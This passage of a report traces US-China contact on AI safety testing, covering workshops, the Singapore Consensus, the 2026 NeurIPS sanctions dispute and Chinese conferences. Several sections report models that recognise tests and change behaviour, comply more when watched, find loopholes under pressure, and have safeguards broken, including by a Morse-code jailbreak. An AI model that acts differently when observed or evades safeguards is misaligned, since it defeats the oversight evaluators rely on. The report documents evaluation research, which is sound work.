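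FAR.AI gives no affiliation for most of the people who gave short talks, so the speakers from China are hard to count. Yinpeng Dong, whom FAR.AI listed at Tsinghua a year later, presented a way to make a model safer by using its step-by-step reasoning. Jiaming Ji presented a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception.

Three days later, Singapore's government hosted its own conference for more than 100 people from 11 countries. The conference produced a list of research priorities, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). At least nine speakers from the FAR.AI workshop also contributed to it, including Heidecke, Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper, then at MIT.

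A committee of eight wrote the first draft, drawing on the international scientific report that Bengio chairs and on other research agendas. Three members worked in the United States (Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Max Tegmark of MIT) and two in China (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua). All participants could then comment over several rounds, in writing and in person. They contributed as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers.

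The contributor list includes 15 people from Chinese institutions: eight from Tsinghua, two each from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, and one from BAAI. It includes no one from a Chinese company that develops models. The American contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the independent evaluator METR.

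The same laboratories were hard to find in Shanghai in July, but the Singapore list suggests that they were not avoiding Chinese researchers altogether.

### What the Consensus recommends on testing

Song and colleagues write that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and the sentence reappears in the 2026 edition. One of their examples is a model that gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model was released.

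They divide the weaknesses of existing measurements into three kinds of validity:

- Internal validity: does the score reflect a real ability, or only skill at taking the test?
- External validity: do the results hold outside the laboratory?
- Construct validity: does the test measure the abstract thing it claims to measure, such as deception?

A test can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. The Shanghai persuasion experiment used real people, which is good for external validity. But its evaluators counted even the smallest shift in opinion as success, a construct validity problem that recruiting more participants would not fix.

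The Consensus also recommends a way to test models in which, ideally, the evaluator could not see the model's parameters and the developer could not see which tests the evaluator ran. An American company could then let a Shanghai laboratory test its model without risking theft, and the laboratory would not have to worry that the company had trained the model on the test questions. The participants thought this was technically possible, but someone still had to build it and decide how much access each kind of test needs.

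Of the document's ideas, the "area of mutual interest" bears most directly on relations between the two countries. It means research that competitors gain from sharing. The standard comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. Another is warnings, since a company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to tell others so that they can prepare. Song and colleagues exclude methods for drawing out *more* dangerous abilities from a model, because those could be sensitive to share.

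That exception matters more than it seems, because a weak attempt to get a model to do its worst makes the model look safer than it is. Two laboratories can agree on a threshold and exchange scores, but if they can't tell each other how they got the scores, neither can be sure the other tried hard enough.

### The second edition

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, after ICLR had moved to Rio. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the results.

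Chinese participation grew to 22 people, including organisers. Participants now included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, the security company RealAI and CAICT. Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen joined the steering committee. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and Casper of Harvard were two of the three lead writers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were represented again.

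CAISI, the US government's evaluator, appears on neither list, although its counterparts in Britain, Japan and South Korea appear on both. The two editions are therefore good evidence that American companies and professors will write about testing with Chinese colleagues, but not that the US government will.

The new edition deals at length with evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Proposed remedies include removing clues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour while it runs.

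They also list what an evaluation report should state:

- the version of the system
- the environment, and how the model interacted with it
- the task
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities
- what counted as success
- the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk

If both sides followed this list, their scores would still not be comparable, but readers could at least see why they differed.

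The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial models. To get closer to the worst case, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing versions of a model that have not learned to refuse, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its parameters. Developers can easily do all of this with their own models, but a foreign evaluator can do it only with open-weight models. An outside test of Alibaba's open models could therefore be more thorough than one of Claude.

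Both editions call for risk thresholds without setting any. The 2026 text treats "practical thresholds" as a subject for further research. The word "consensus" in the title slightly overstates the agreement, since it is much easier to agree that thresholds are needed than to agree on their values.

### San Diego, December 2025

FAR.AI's workshop before NeurIPS, on 1 and 2 December, drew more than 300 researchers, twice as many as the one in Singapore. It was also much more American. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists 37 speakers and panellists, and only one of them, Yisen Wang of Peking University, worked at an institution in China. Wang gave a short talk on finding and reactivating safety mechanisms that later training had hidden in a model.

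US visas may partly explain the speaker list, but FAR.AI doesn't say whom it invited or who had to decline. Many speakers came from American laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, and the list might have been similar in any city.

Several of the results would have interested Chinese evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models. He had no clear solution, because training a model not to mention being tested may only teach it to hide its awareness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the 18 models in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report that July. If Hobbhahn's figures are a guide, awareness was probably a small problem for that model's results and would be a larger one for tests of its successors.

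Dawn Song showed that AI agents could solve real security problems cheaply, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a success rate of 67% when given more attempts. Anka Reuel of Stanford criticised the benchmarks. Reuel's group had collected 46 good practices for building them. It found that many benchmarks were too poorly documented for anyone to repeat the test and gave no way to tell real differences between models from noise.

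The talks on safeguards were particularly relevant to Chinese developers, who release many of their best models with open weights. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that testers had eventually broken through the safeguards of every system they tried. The time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months, but open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. Casper had found roughly 7,000 models on the Hugging Face website that people had altered to remove their safeguards. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, opened the workshop by saying that "we're only as safe as the least safe model", and argued for safety methods good enough that developers in every country would want them for commercial reasons.

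### Seoul, July 2026

The workshop before ICML in Seoul, on 6 July 2026, drew nearly 200 people. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names 26 speakers and moderators, three of whom worked at Chinese institutions: Changyi Li of Fudan University, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua and Jiayu Shen of Alibaba. The increase from one at the earlier workshop could easily be chance, given such small numbers. But all three talked about how to check what a model does, so an American evaluator had more to learn from than at the earlier workshop.

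Li presented AutoControl Arena, a system that builds test situations automatically. Dangerous behaviour often appears only when an agent has a certain mix of tools, incentives and pressure, and constructing such situations by hand takes a long time. Li's system uses ordinary code for the parts that have to work reliably and a language model for the story around them. In a simulated office, for example, code might track which files exist while the language model writes emails from an impatient manager. The system then runs an agent in this setting and audits the agent's actions.

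Li's team checked that the invented situations were realistic by reproducing failures that laboratories had already seen in real use. The results also matched those from environments built by hand. The main finding was that models that looked safe under normal conditions often behaved badly when pressure increased, and the decline was sometimes larger in stronger models. Stronger models refused obviously harmful requests more reliably, but they were better at finding loopholes when the harm was hidden in a realistic task.

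Lu Wang of the University of Michigan had a related result. Wang's test gives a model an instruction that conflicts with its values and varies the stated chance that someone is watching. Models obeyed more often when they believed they were being monitored, and the gap widened steadily as the stated chance of monitoring rose. Li, who was in the same building, had varied pressure rather than observation, and an obvious next experiment is to vary both.

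Dong spoke about checking an agent's work. An agent can produce a medical diagnosis in seconds, but confirming it takes an expert and a review of the evidence. Dong's method uses guidelines from the field to assess whether each of the agent's steps made a correct decision more or less likely. This separated sound from unsound reasoning much better than looking at the final answer alone. Dong also proposed measuring loss of control as a combination of a bad goal, the ability to do harm and the ability to escape oversight, since none of the three is enough by itself.

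Speaking at a trade exhibition, Shen described Alibaba's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It turns six principles into 43 guidelines and ranks whose instructions come first. Alibaba can test whether a model follows a single clear rule, but Shen said that testing for consistency with the whole document was still an unsolved problem.

### How long to let a model think

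Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the talk in Seoul with the most direct consequences for comparing American and Chinese results. On one cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered. When Brown plotted the scores against thinking time, the gap was much larger.

Evaluators can't solve this by letting every model generate text until its score stops rising, because the newest models' scores keep rising past tens of millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Brown advised testing at several token limits and extrapolating.

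Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens and 28% with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase adds another 8 points, the score with *T* million tokens is 20 + 8 × log₁₀(*T*). The score reaches 40%, the yellow line that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used for its main hacking test, at about 316 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens will report a score halfway to the line, while one with enough money for the longer test will report a crossing. The trend may not continue that far, so an extrapolated crossing is a reason to run the longer test if anyone can afford it.

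The Shanghai evaluators gave each model one run of 30 messages, so their scores fall near the low-budget end of such a curve. Any threshold that two countries share would also have to specify the testing budget.

### Who was missing from the discussion

| Meeting | Date | Attendance | People listed at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI workshop, Singapore | 23 April 2025 | 150+ | Unclear, since most short talks have no affiliation |
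| First Singapore Consensus conference | 26 April 2025 | 100+ | 15 contributors |
| FAR.AI workshop, San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | 300+ | 1 of 37 speakers and panellists |
| Second Singapore Consensus conference | 18–19 May 2026 | 100+ | 22 contributors and organisers |
| FAR.AI workshop, Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | 3 of 26 speakers and moderators |

The figures for the Singapore conferences and the FAR.AI workshops aren't directly comparable, because contributing to a document is easier than being chosen to speak. Chinese researchers may also have been in the audience in San Diego and Seoul. Still, the conferences organized to bring the two countries together had many more Chinese participants than the workshops whose hosts mainly wanted good talks.

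In Seoul, the gap was most obvious in the panel on how different countries govern AI. It had speakers from the EU's AI Office, the British and South Korean institutes and Harvard, but nobody from China. Casper told the audience that most government bodies either regulate companies, like the EU's, or test models by invitation, like Britain's, and that China fits neither pattern, but the panel had nobody from CAICT to explain what China does instead.

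Nobody from DeepSeek is among the named speakers, an odd omission at a workshop that spent so much time on open-weight models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face reported that, among the site's twenty most-downloaded authors, about 75% of downloads went to models developed in China. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI said that a publicly known trick for bypassing the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4.

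Myuhng-Joo Kim, of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, gave the panel's best example of joint testing. Over six months, the Korean institute and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak private data, using twelve scenarios and two independent sets of testing tools. Both found that an agent can complete a task perfectly and still leak sensitive information along the way. Kim concluded that countries can cooperate on tests without having the same laws. An American and a Chinese laboratory could copy the design quite easily, since they would only have to agree on the scenarios and could each keep their own tools.

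### Counting joint papers

Papers with authors in both countries are another sign of contact. Will Knight counted them at NeurIPS for WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,497 | 5,290 |
| With US and Chinese institutions | 134 | 141 |
| Share | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Knight reasonably calls the level fairly constant, though the number of joint papers grew by only 5% while the conference grew by 18%. The 141 joint papers made up about one in 38 papers at a conference where the two countries supplied much of the programme. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers for the research group AI World and name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. According to KrASIA, their data show that Tsinghua had more authors with accepted papers than any other institution, followed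 by Google.

US and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together across all areas of AI in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

Knight used an AI coding tool to search each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions, and checked as many results as possible by hand. One author with posts at universities in both countries could presumably make a paper count as "joint", while a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and an American colleague there doesn't count.

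The search also didn't sort papers by subject, so it doesn't show how many of the 141 were about safety or, more narrowly, about testing models for dangerous abilities.

A list of authors also does not show where they met. Katherine Gorman, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, told Knight that students and their advisers often keep working together long after the student has left. The count therefore includes someone who earns a doctorate at Princeton, takes a job in Shanghai and finishes a last paper with the old adviser, without having met anyone new. It misses two evaluators who compare message limits at a workshop and both change their tests afterwards without writing a paper together. Both years' figures predate March 2026, when a sanctions rule at NeurIPS set off a Chinese boycott.

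## March 2026: the NeurIPS sanctions rule and the Chinese boycott

On Monday 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS Foundation, the California nonprofit that runs the conference, released its handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. In it, the foundation told researchers from institutions under US sanctions that NeurIPS could not accept their papers. The foundation had apologised and narrowed the rule by Friday, but by then China's main computing society had called for a boycott and the country's national science federation had cut off travel funding.

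### The week of 23 March

Sources disagree about when the dispute began. The organisers' statement doesn't date the handbook, and WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* puts the start in mid-March. Three other reports give 23 March: Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* and an article in The Wire China. Some accounts give 25 March, which is when the first major Chinese response came out.

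The foundation wrote in the handbook that US law did not let it provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. Caixin reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes an older restriction that covered only the Treasury's SDN list of people and organisations that Americans generally may not deal with. Both reports could be right if NeurIPS had followed the older restriction without spelling it out for authors.

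On 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF) urged computer scientists in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the organisers did not promptly correct the sanctions rule. Zhan Yuan of the newspaper *Guangming Daily* reproduced CCF's statement.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated federation of scientists and engineers, joined in on Thursday, accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). The organisers posted a first response on X that day but did not apologise. Apparently in that post, they defended the rule as a matter of "legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and said they were taking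 legal advice.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) followed its criticism with two measures, announced in its *Statement* (2026) on Friday 27 March. It stopped taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for CAST projects. WIRED dates the measures to Thursday, but CAST's statement is dated Friday and Reuters also gives Friday. The time difference between Beijing and the United States may explain this.

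NeurIPS (2026) soon apologized, explaining that a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers had led it to link to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It changed the link and limited the rule to the SDN list.

### Which lists the first wording reached

The US government keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and the consequences of being listed can differ greatly from one list to another. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned blog analysis from the day after the apology, gives the most detailed comparison for this case. Its legal points are informed but unofficial.

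| List | Kept by | What Americans may not do | First wording | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Deal with those listed at all, including by providing services | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | Trade the companies' public securities | Barred | Allowed |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Sell them US goods without a licence | Disputed | Allowed |

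An institution can be on more than one list, in which case Americans must follow the rules of the strictest one. The US government also freezes the assets of anyone on the SDN list, as Northwestern University explains in its guide for staff who host foreign researchers.

The disputed cell in the table matters for safety evaluation because BAAI, which tests models, is on the Entity List. The first wording probably did not exclude BAAI's researchers. The Transmitter and the blog both identify the first link as OFAC's own search tool, which covers the Treasury's lists, and the Entity List is kept by the Commerce Department. WIRED reported that the database behind the link included the Entity List, which would have excluded them, but it was probably wrong. The handbook referred only to "sanctioned institutions", so BAAI's researchers could not have known from it whether they were excluded.

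### One company on the wider list

The correction affected Huawei, for example, because the telecoms and chip company is on the military-industrial list but not the SDN list. Suppose a Huawei engineer and a Tsinghua doctoral student had written a paper on testing AI agents for deception and wanted to know in the last week of March whether they could submit it.

If they had followed the link on Monday and searched for "Huawei", they would have found a match. The result would have shown which list Huawei was on, but the handbook's rule did not distinguish between lists. The engineer would therefore have counted as representing a sanctioned institution, and the paper would have been excluded, costing the student the publication too. The Wire China also read the rule as a ban on listed organisations and their collaborators.

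US law required none of this. The military-industrial list bars American investors from buying Huawei's publicly traded securities, but it doesn't stop a Stanford professor from reviewing a Huawei paper. After Friday's correction, the two authors could submit.

Huawei's place on the Entity List had caused a similar dispute in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. CCF reacted much as it did in 2026. The Commerce Department then clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review, and IEEE lifted the restriction. Researchers who remembered this had good reason to think the question was settled.

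Some of the confusion in March came from the press. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article put Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list. If that were true, the correction would not have helped any of them. The blog puts Huawei and SMIC on the military-industrial list, which is consistent with NeurIPS's account that it had gone further than the law required.

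### The figure of 873

Tang reports for the business news service Yicai that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list, but gives no source for the count. Many accounts of the dispute instead give 873 as the number of Chinese institutions the rule barred.

Even if the count is correct, it doesn't measure how many research institutions the original rule shut out. It covers only the SDN list, which NeurIPS kept in the rule, so all 873 would still be barred after the apology. It leaves out the institutions that the correction let back in, such as Huawei. There is also no reason to think that most of the 873 do research. The Treasury often uses the list against militants and drug traffickers, and a ban from NeurIPS doesn't affect a shipping firm that never meant to submit a paper. The Wire China describes the wider database as including "dozens" of Chinese entities, among them large telecoms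 firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. That is still a count of companies, and the number of barred institutions that would have submitted papers is unknown.

### When reviewing a paper counts as a service

The NeurIPS Foundation is registered in the United States, so it has to obey US sanctions wherever the conference meets. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, it may not deal with anyone on the SDN list, and providing a service is a form of dealing. What nobody has settled is whether peer review is a service in this sense. No court has ruled on it directly, according to the blog, and the nearest precedents all leave room for doubt:

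- In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. IEEE's journals could go on reviewing and copy-editing those papers. That decision concerned whole countries, however, and not people the Treasury had listed by name.
- The Act exempts "informational materials", which protects a finished paper. It is less clear that the exemption protects the work of reviewers who help an author improve an unfinished one.
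- In a 2024 settlement of a lawsuit, *GPE v. OFAC*, the office accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service. The conditions were narrow, and they included no payments and no technical assistance.

A reviewer's report is arguably technical assistance, since a good one tells the authors how to fix their experiment. A cautious lawyer would probably advise NeurIPS to turn away papers from anyone on the SDN list, because the foundation would be held responsible if it got the law wrong. But the law is less certain than NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the page with the corrected rule, suggests when it describes such services as "strictly prohibited". Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have stated whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

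The corrected rule is also problematic, because it may cover more people connected to each organisation even though it shortened the list of organisations. It applies to anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" an organisation on the SDN list, whereas the first version mentioned only people representing a sanctioned institution. For example, a university professor who consults for a listed company one day a week doesn't represent the company when submitting a paper on university work, but is arguably affiliated with it. NeurIPS could see the connection, because its handbook requires authors to declare even part-time consulting to avoid conflicts of interest among reviewers.

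The organisers also place OFAC in the State Department, but it is part of the Treasury. A later version of the NeurIPS handbook (2026) repeats the error and refers authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". NeurIPS rewrote this text to correct a legal mistake, so the error is odd, though harmless in itself.

The more serious worry for Chinese authors is that the correction may not last. The Commerce Department settled the 2019 dispute by clarifying its own rules, but OFAC issued no clarification in 2026. The foundation read its obligations more narrowly than it had on Monday, and it could read them more broadly again if the Treasury became stricter. ICML and ICLR, whose organisers are also American nonprofits, face much the same legal question.

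### Mistake or politics

The organisers said they meant only to comply with the law and never intended to exclude anyone it didn't cover. The facts mostly support them. The wider ban had no legal basis, the conference would have lost papers, reviewers and perhaps sponsors because of it, and the foundation dropped it within four days. NeurIPS described the corrected policy as consistent with its own past practice and with that of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society.

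But the miscommunication must have involved more than a wrong link. The foundation's sentence about "sanctioned institutions" was itself too broad, and when researchers complained, the organisers at first defended it as a legal requirement. The volunteers who organise the 2026 conference distanced themselves somewhat from the foundation, writing that they were "particularly saddened" to learn what had happened.

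CCF and CAST both called the rule a politicisation of science. Part of the complaint is that American law decides who may take part in an international conference, which is true whatever NeurIPS intended and remained true after the correction. Chinese researchers also have little say in how the foundation is run. According to the blog, its board in 2025 included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution. The 2026 organising committee is more mixed. Yisen Wang of Peking University, who spoke at the San Diego safety workshop in 2025, is one of the tutorial chairs, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group helps run the evaluations and datasets track. Lijun Wu, another Chinese member of the committee, wrote on social media that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

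CAST is close to the Chinese government, which restricts its own researchers' travel, so it is hardly a neutral defender of open science. But its complaint about the first wording was correct, and many people with no connection to that government agreed with it.

### Reviewers who withdrew

NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review its papers, including area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. WIRED counted at least six researchers who announced that they had declined to be area chairs in 2026. They included Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020, and Yuliang Xiu of Westlake University in Hangzhou. Xiu pointed out that some of the sanctioned companies had sponsored the conference. Caixin's digest also lists two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who turned down senior roles.

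Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers and called the policy "absurd", though Tan was neither at a listed institution nor a citizen of a sanctioned country. Tan welcomed Friday's correction but still disliked that academic publishing depends on decisions in Washington.

These withdrawals were too few to disrupt the conference. In 2025 it had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, according to NeurIPS (2025), so six would be about 0.3% of the area chairs. The threat was that Chinese researchers would do as CCF asked. NeurIPS doesn't publish reviewers' nationalities, but the papers give some idea of how much it depends on China. The Economist, cited by WIRED, found that roughly half of the papers in 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, many of whom now work abroad.

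Estimates for institutions inside China vary more. The blog puts their share of accepted papers at 12 to 15%, which looks too low. Tsinghua alone was on 390 of the 5,290 papers, or 7%, and the AI World analysis behind The Wire China's report showed China overtaking the United States. On either estimate, losing even half of these institutions' authors and their reviews would have hurt the conference.

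The Chinese response probably made the organisers correct the rule faster, but it is unclear whether they would have done so otherwise. Their apology came soon after CAST's announcement, but they were already taking legal advice the day before, and researchers outside China were angry too.

### What the boycott asked researchers to give up

CAST's measures were narrower than most of the coverage suggested. WIRED reported that CAST would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers when evaluating future research funding, and the blog warned of effects on tenure. The statement covers only applications for CAST's own projects, and even for those, CAST will still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese scientific society has evaluated it fairly. A Chinese researcher with other funding and no plans to apply to CAST would lose only the chance of a travel grant.

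A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China in April that many colleagues would not submit because they worried that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors at different institutions and companies faced different risks. For example, a student who needs a top publication to find a job could reasonably want to submit a paper even if a professor on the team, who depends on state grants, did not.

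CAST had not changed its position by then, about three weeks after the apology. It is unclear whether it has done so since, or whether CCF withdrew its call for a boycott. CCF had said it would remove NeurIPS from its recommended list if NeurIPS did not correct the rule, so the correction made it easy for CCF to drop the matter.

Submissions to IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, hint at how much CCF's ranking matters to authors. After CCF downgraded the conference, Chinese researchers still submitted the most papers to its 2026 meeting. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the event by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports this and says that visas kept many of them from attending. However, a lower ranking is a milder signal than a call for a boycott, and researchers had no reason to think that submitting to IJCAI was disloyal.

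### NeurIPS 2026

The dispute can't have caused the choice of Sydney for the main conference in December, because news reports in March already gave it as the location. Meeting in Australia helps some Chinese authors with visas, but it doesn't affect the sanctions rule. The foundation would have to move out of the United States to escape the rule. Some researchers proposed this in March, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called it "the natural solution to a lot of problems".

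Nobody yet knows how many Chinese researchers stayed away. The paper deadline was in May, after the correction but only weeks after CAST had left its measures in place. A fall in the number of papers from Chinese institutions would suggest that the boycott had an effect, especially if their share of the total also fell. Attendance will be harder to interpret, because Sydney may draw Chinese authors who could not have travelled to San Diego, and attendance could therefore be high even if many researchers joined the boycott.

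Relations do not seem to have broken down completely. On 2 December the Chinese portal NetEase (网易) carried *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), which celebrates Tie-Yan Liu as the first NeurIPS invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. One prominent speaker is weak evidence of what doctoral students decided in May, but his invitation would be a strange thing to celebrate if attending had become shameful.

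No safety workshop is known to have been cancelled over the sanctions rule, though some may have lost Chinese speakers or authors without announcing it. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals, many more than the year before, and accepted 102. The Sydney workshops include Trustworthy AI Evaluation, a session called "Who Verifies the Agents?" and the third edition of Agents in the Wild, an agent-safety workshop that met in Rio earlier in the year. Paris has a workshop on language model security.

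Workshops also gave hesitant authors a second chance to submit. The suggested deadline for workshop papers was 29 August, five months after the apology, when anger had presumably subsided. Because these papers stay out of the official proceedings, CAST's refusal to recognise papers "accepted by NeurIPS 2026" may not apply to them. An evaluator in Shanghai who did not submit to the main conference in May could still have submitted a four-page paper on testing agents to a Sydney workshop by the August deadline, with less risk of seeming to defy the boycott.

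CAST's plans may extend beyond a one-year boycott. In April, it and other national bodies were asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive, according to a scientist who helps run one. If the events do become more competitive, more Chinese researchers will be able to build a career without presenting abroad, and American evaluators who want to question them about their methods will have to go to China.

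## June and July 2026: testing methods at the Beijing and Shanghai conferences

### Beijing, 12 and 13 June

BAAI's eighth conference opened in Beijing on 12 June 2026, less than three months after the NeurIPS dispute. BAAI reported more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million online, in an announcement carried by Barchart (2026). Two Americans gave keynotes at the opening. Whitfield Diffie shared a Turing Award for helping to invent modern cryptography, and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. BAAI said that Diffie attended in person but did not say whether Barto did, so Barto may have spoken by video, as Sam Altman did in 2023.

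Neither of them is known for testing AI models. Diffie talked about testing, but mostly of codes. According to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (闫, 2026), he called cryptography the most rigorously developed part of information security and thought AI could help people test and validate it. Safety evaluators have nothing as rigorous. A cryptographer can sometimes prove that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving a known mathematical problem, while someone testing a language model for deception has only a sample of its answers.

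AI safety was one of BAAI's listed themes, but most of the attention went to other topics. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) counted about 200 talks and activities. According to its article *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), the main talking points were world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, and AI that improves itself.

Self-improvement is also a subject for safety tests, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework lists uncontrolled AI research as one of its seven risk areas. On the opening panel, Xiaomi's language-model lead, Luo Fuli, said that the best models were starting to design measures of success and plan experiments, though Luo thought they still trailed top researchers at asking worthwhile questions. Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore doubted that a system could improve itself in a closed loop, without feedback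 from real users. Evaluators could test this by giving a model the same research task with and without outside feedback, but the panel seems to have treated self-improvement mainly as an opportunity.

BAAI's more relevant step for evaluators came a month earlier, in May, when it released FlagSafe, a platform for model safety that covers attacks on models, defences against them, and "white-box" work on what happens inside a model. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists the partners, all of them Chinese universities and institutes. BAAI's earlier platform, FlagEval, had no main heading for safety when it came out in 2023, so FlagSafe fills an obvious gap. Qianlong's *2026北京智源大会开幕 殷勇出席并致辞* (2026) summarises the conference speech by Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, who spoke mostly about building a trillion-yuan industry but also called safety governance a basic guarantee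 of AI's development.

### Shanghai, 17 to 20 July

Xi Jinping attended WAIC in person for the first time in 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). His speech mentioned "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI, which he is not known to have done before.

WAIC 2026 had 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Those figures cover every subject, from chips to robot hands, so they don't show how many people came to discuss safety.

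Concordia AI hosted a forum on the safety of frontier models and agents. Its speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the American scholar Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. They discussed open-weight models, self-improving AI and global governance.

On 19 July Concordia AI also launched the second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In May Concordia had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Such an index can rise because models have become more dangerous or because its makers have changed the tests, so comparisons between the two versions need some care.

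Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In Sixth Tone's article *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*, he said many experts at the forums feared that threats were developing faster than defences. Sixth Tone also found that concern was moving from the harmful text chatbots might write to the actions autonomous agents might take.

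Several visitors from American policy institutions wrote about the week afterwards, including Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America. Neither Triolo nor Sacks mentions a speaker from a large American AI laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none spoke, because the event had more than 140 forums, but it fits the pattern of 2025, when professors and policy people came to Shanghai but few company evaluators did.

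### The evening session on evaluation

On 18 July Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance held an open forum on global AI governance for more than 300 people, according to the institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The most useful meeting for evaluators was a closed-door session CnAISDA organised that evening, "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure: Evaluation, Standards and Cooperation", which over 70 people attended.

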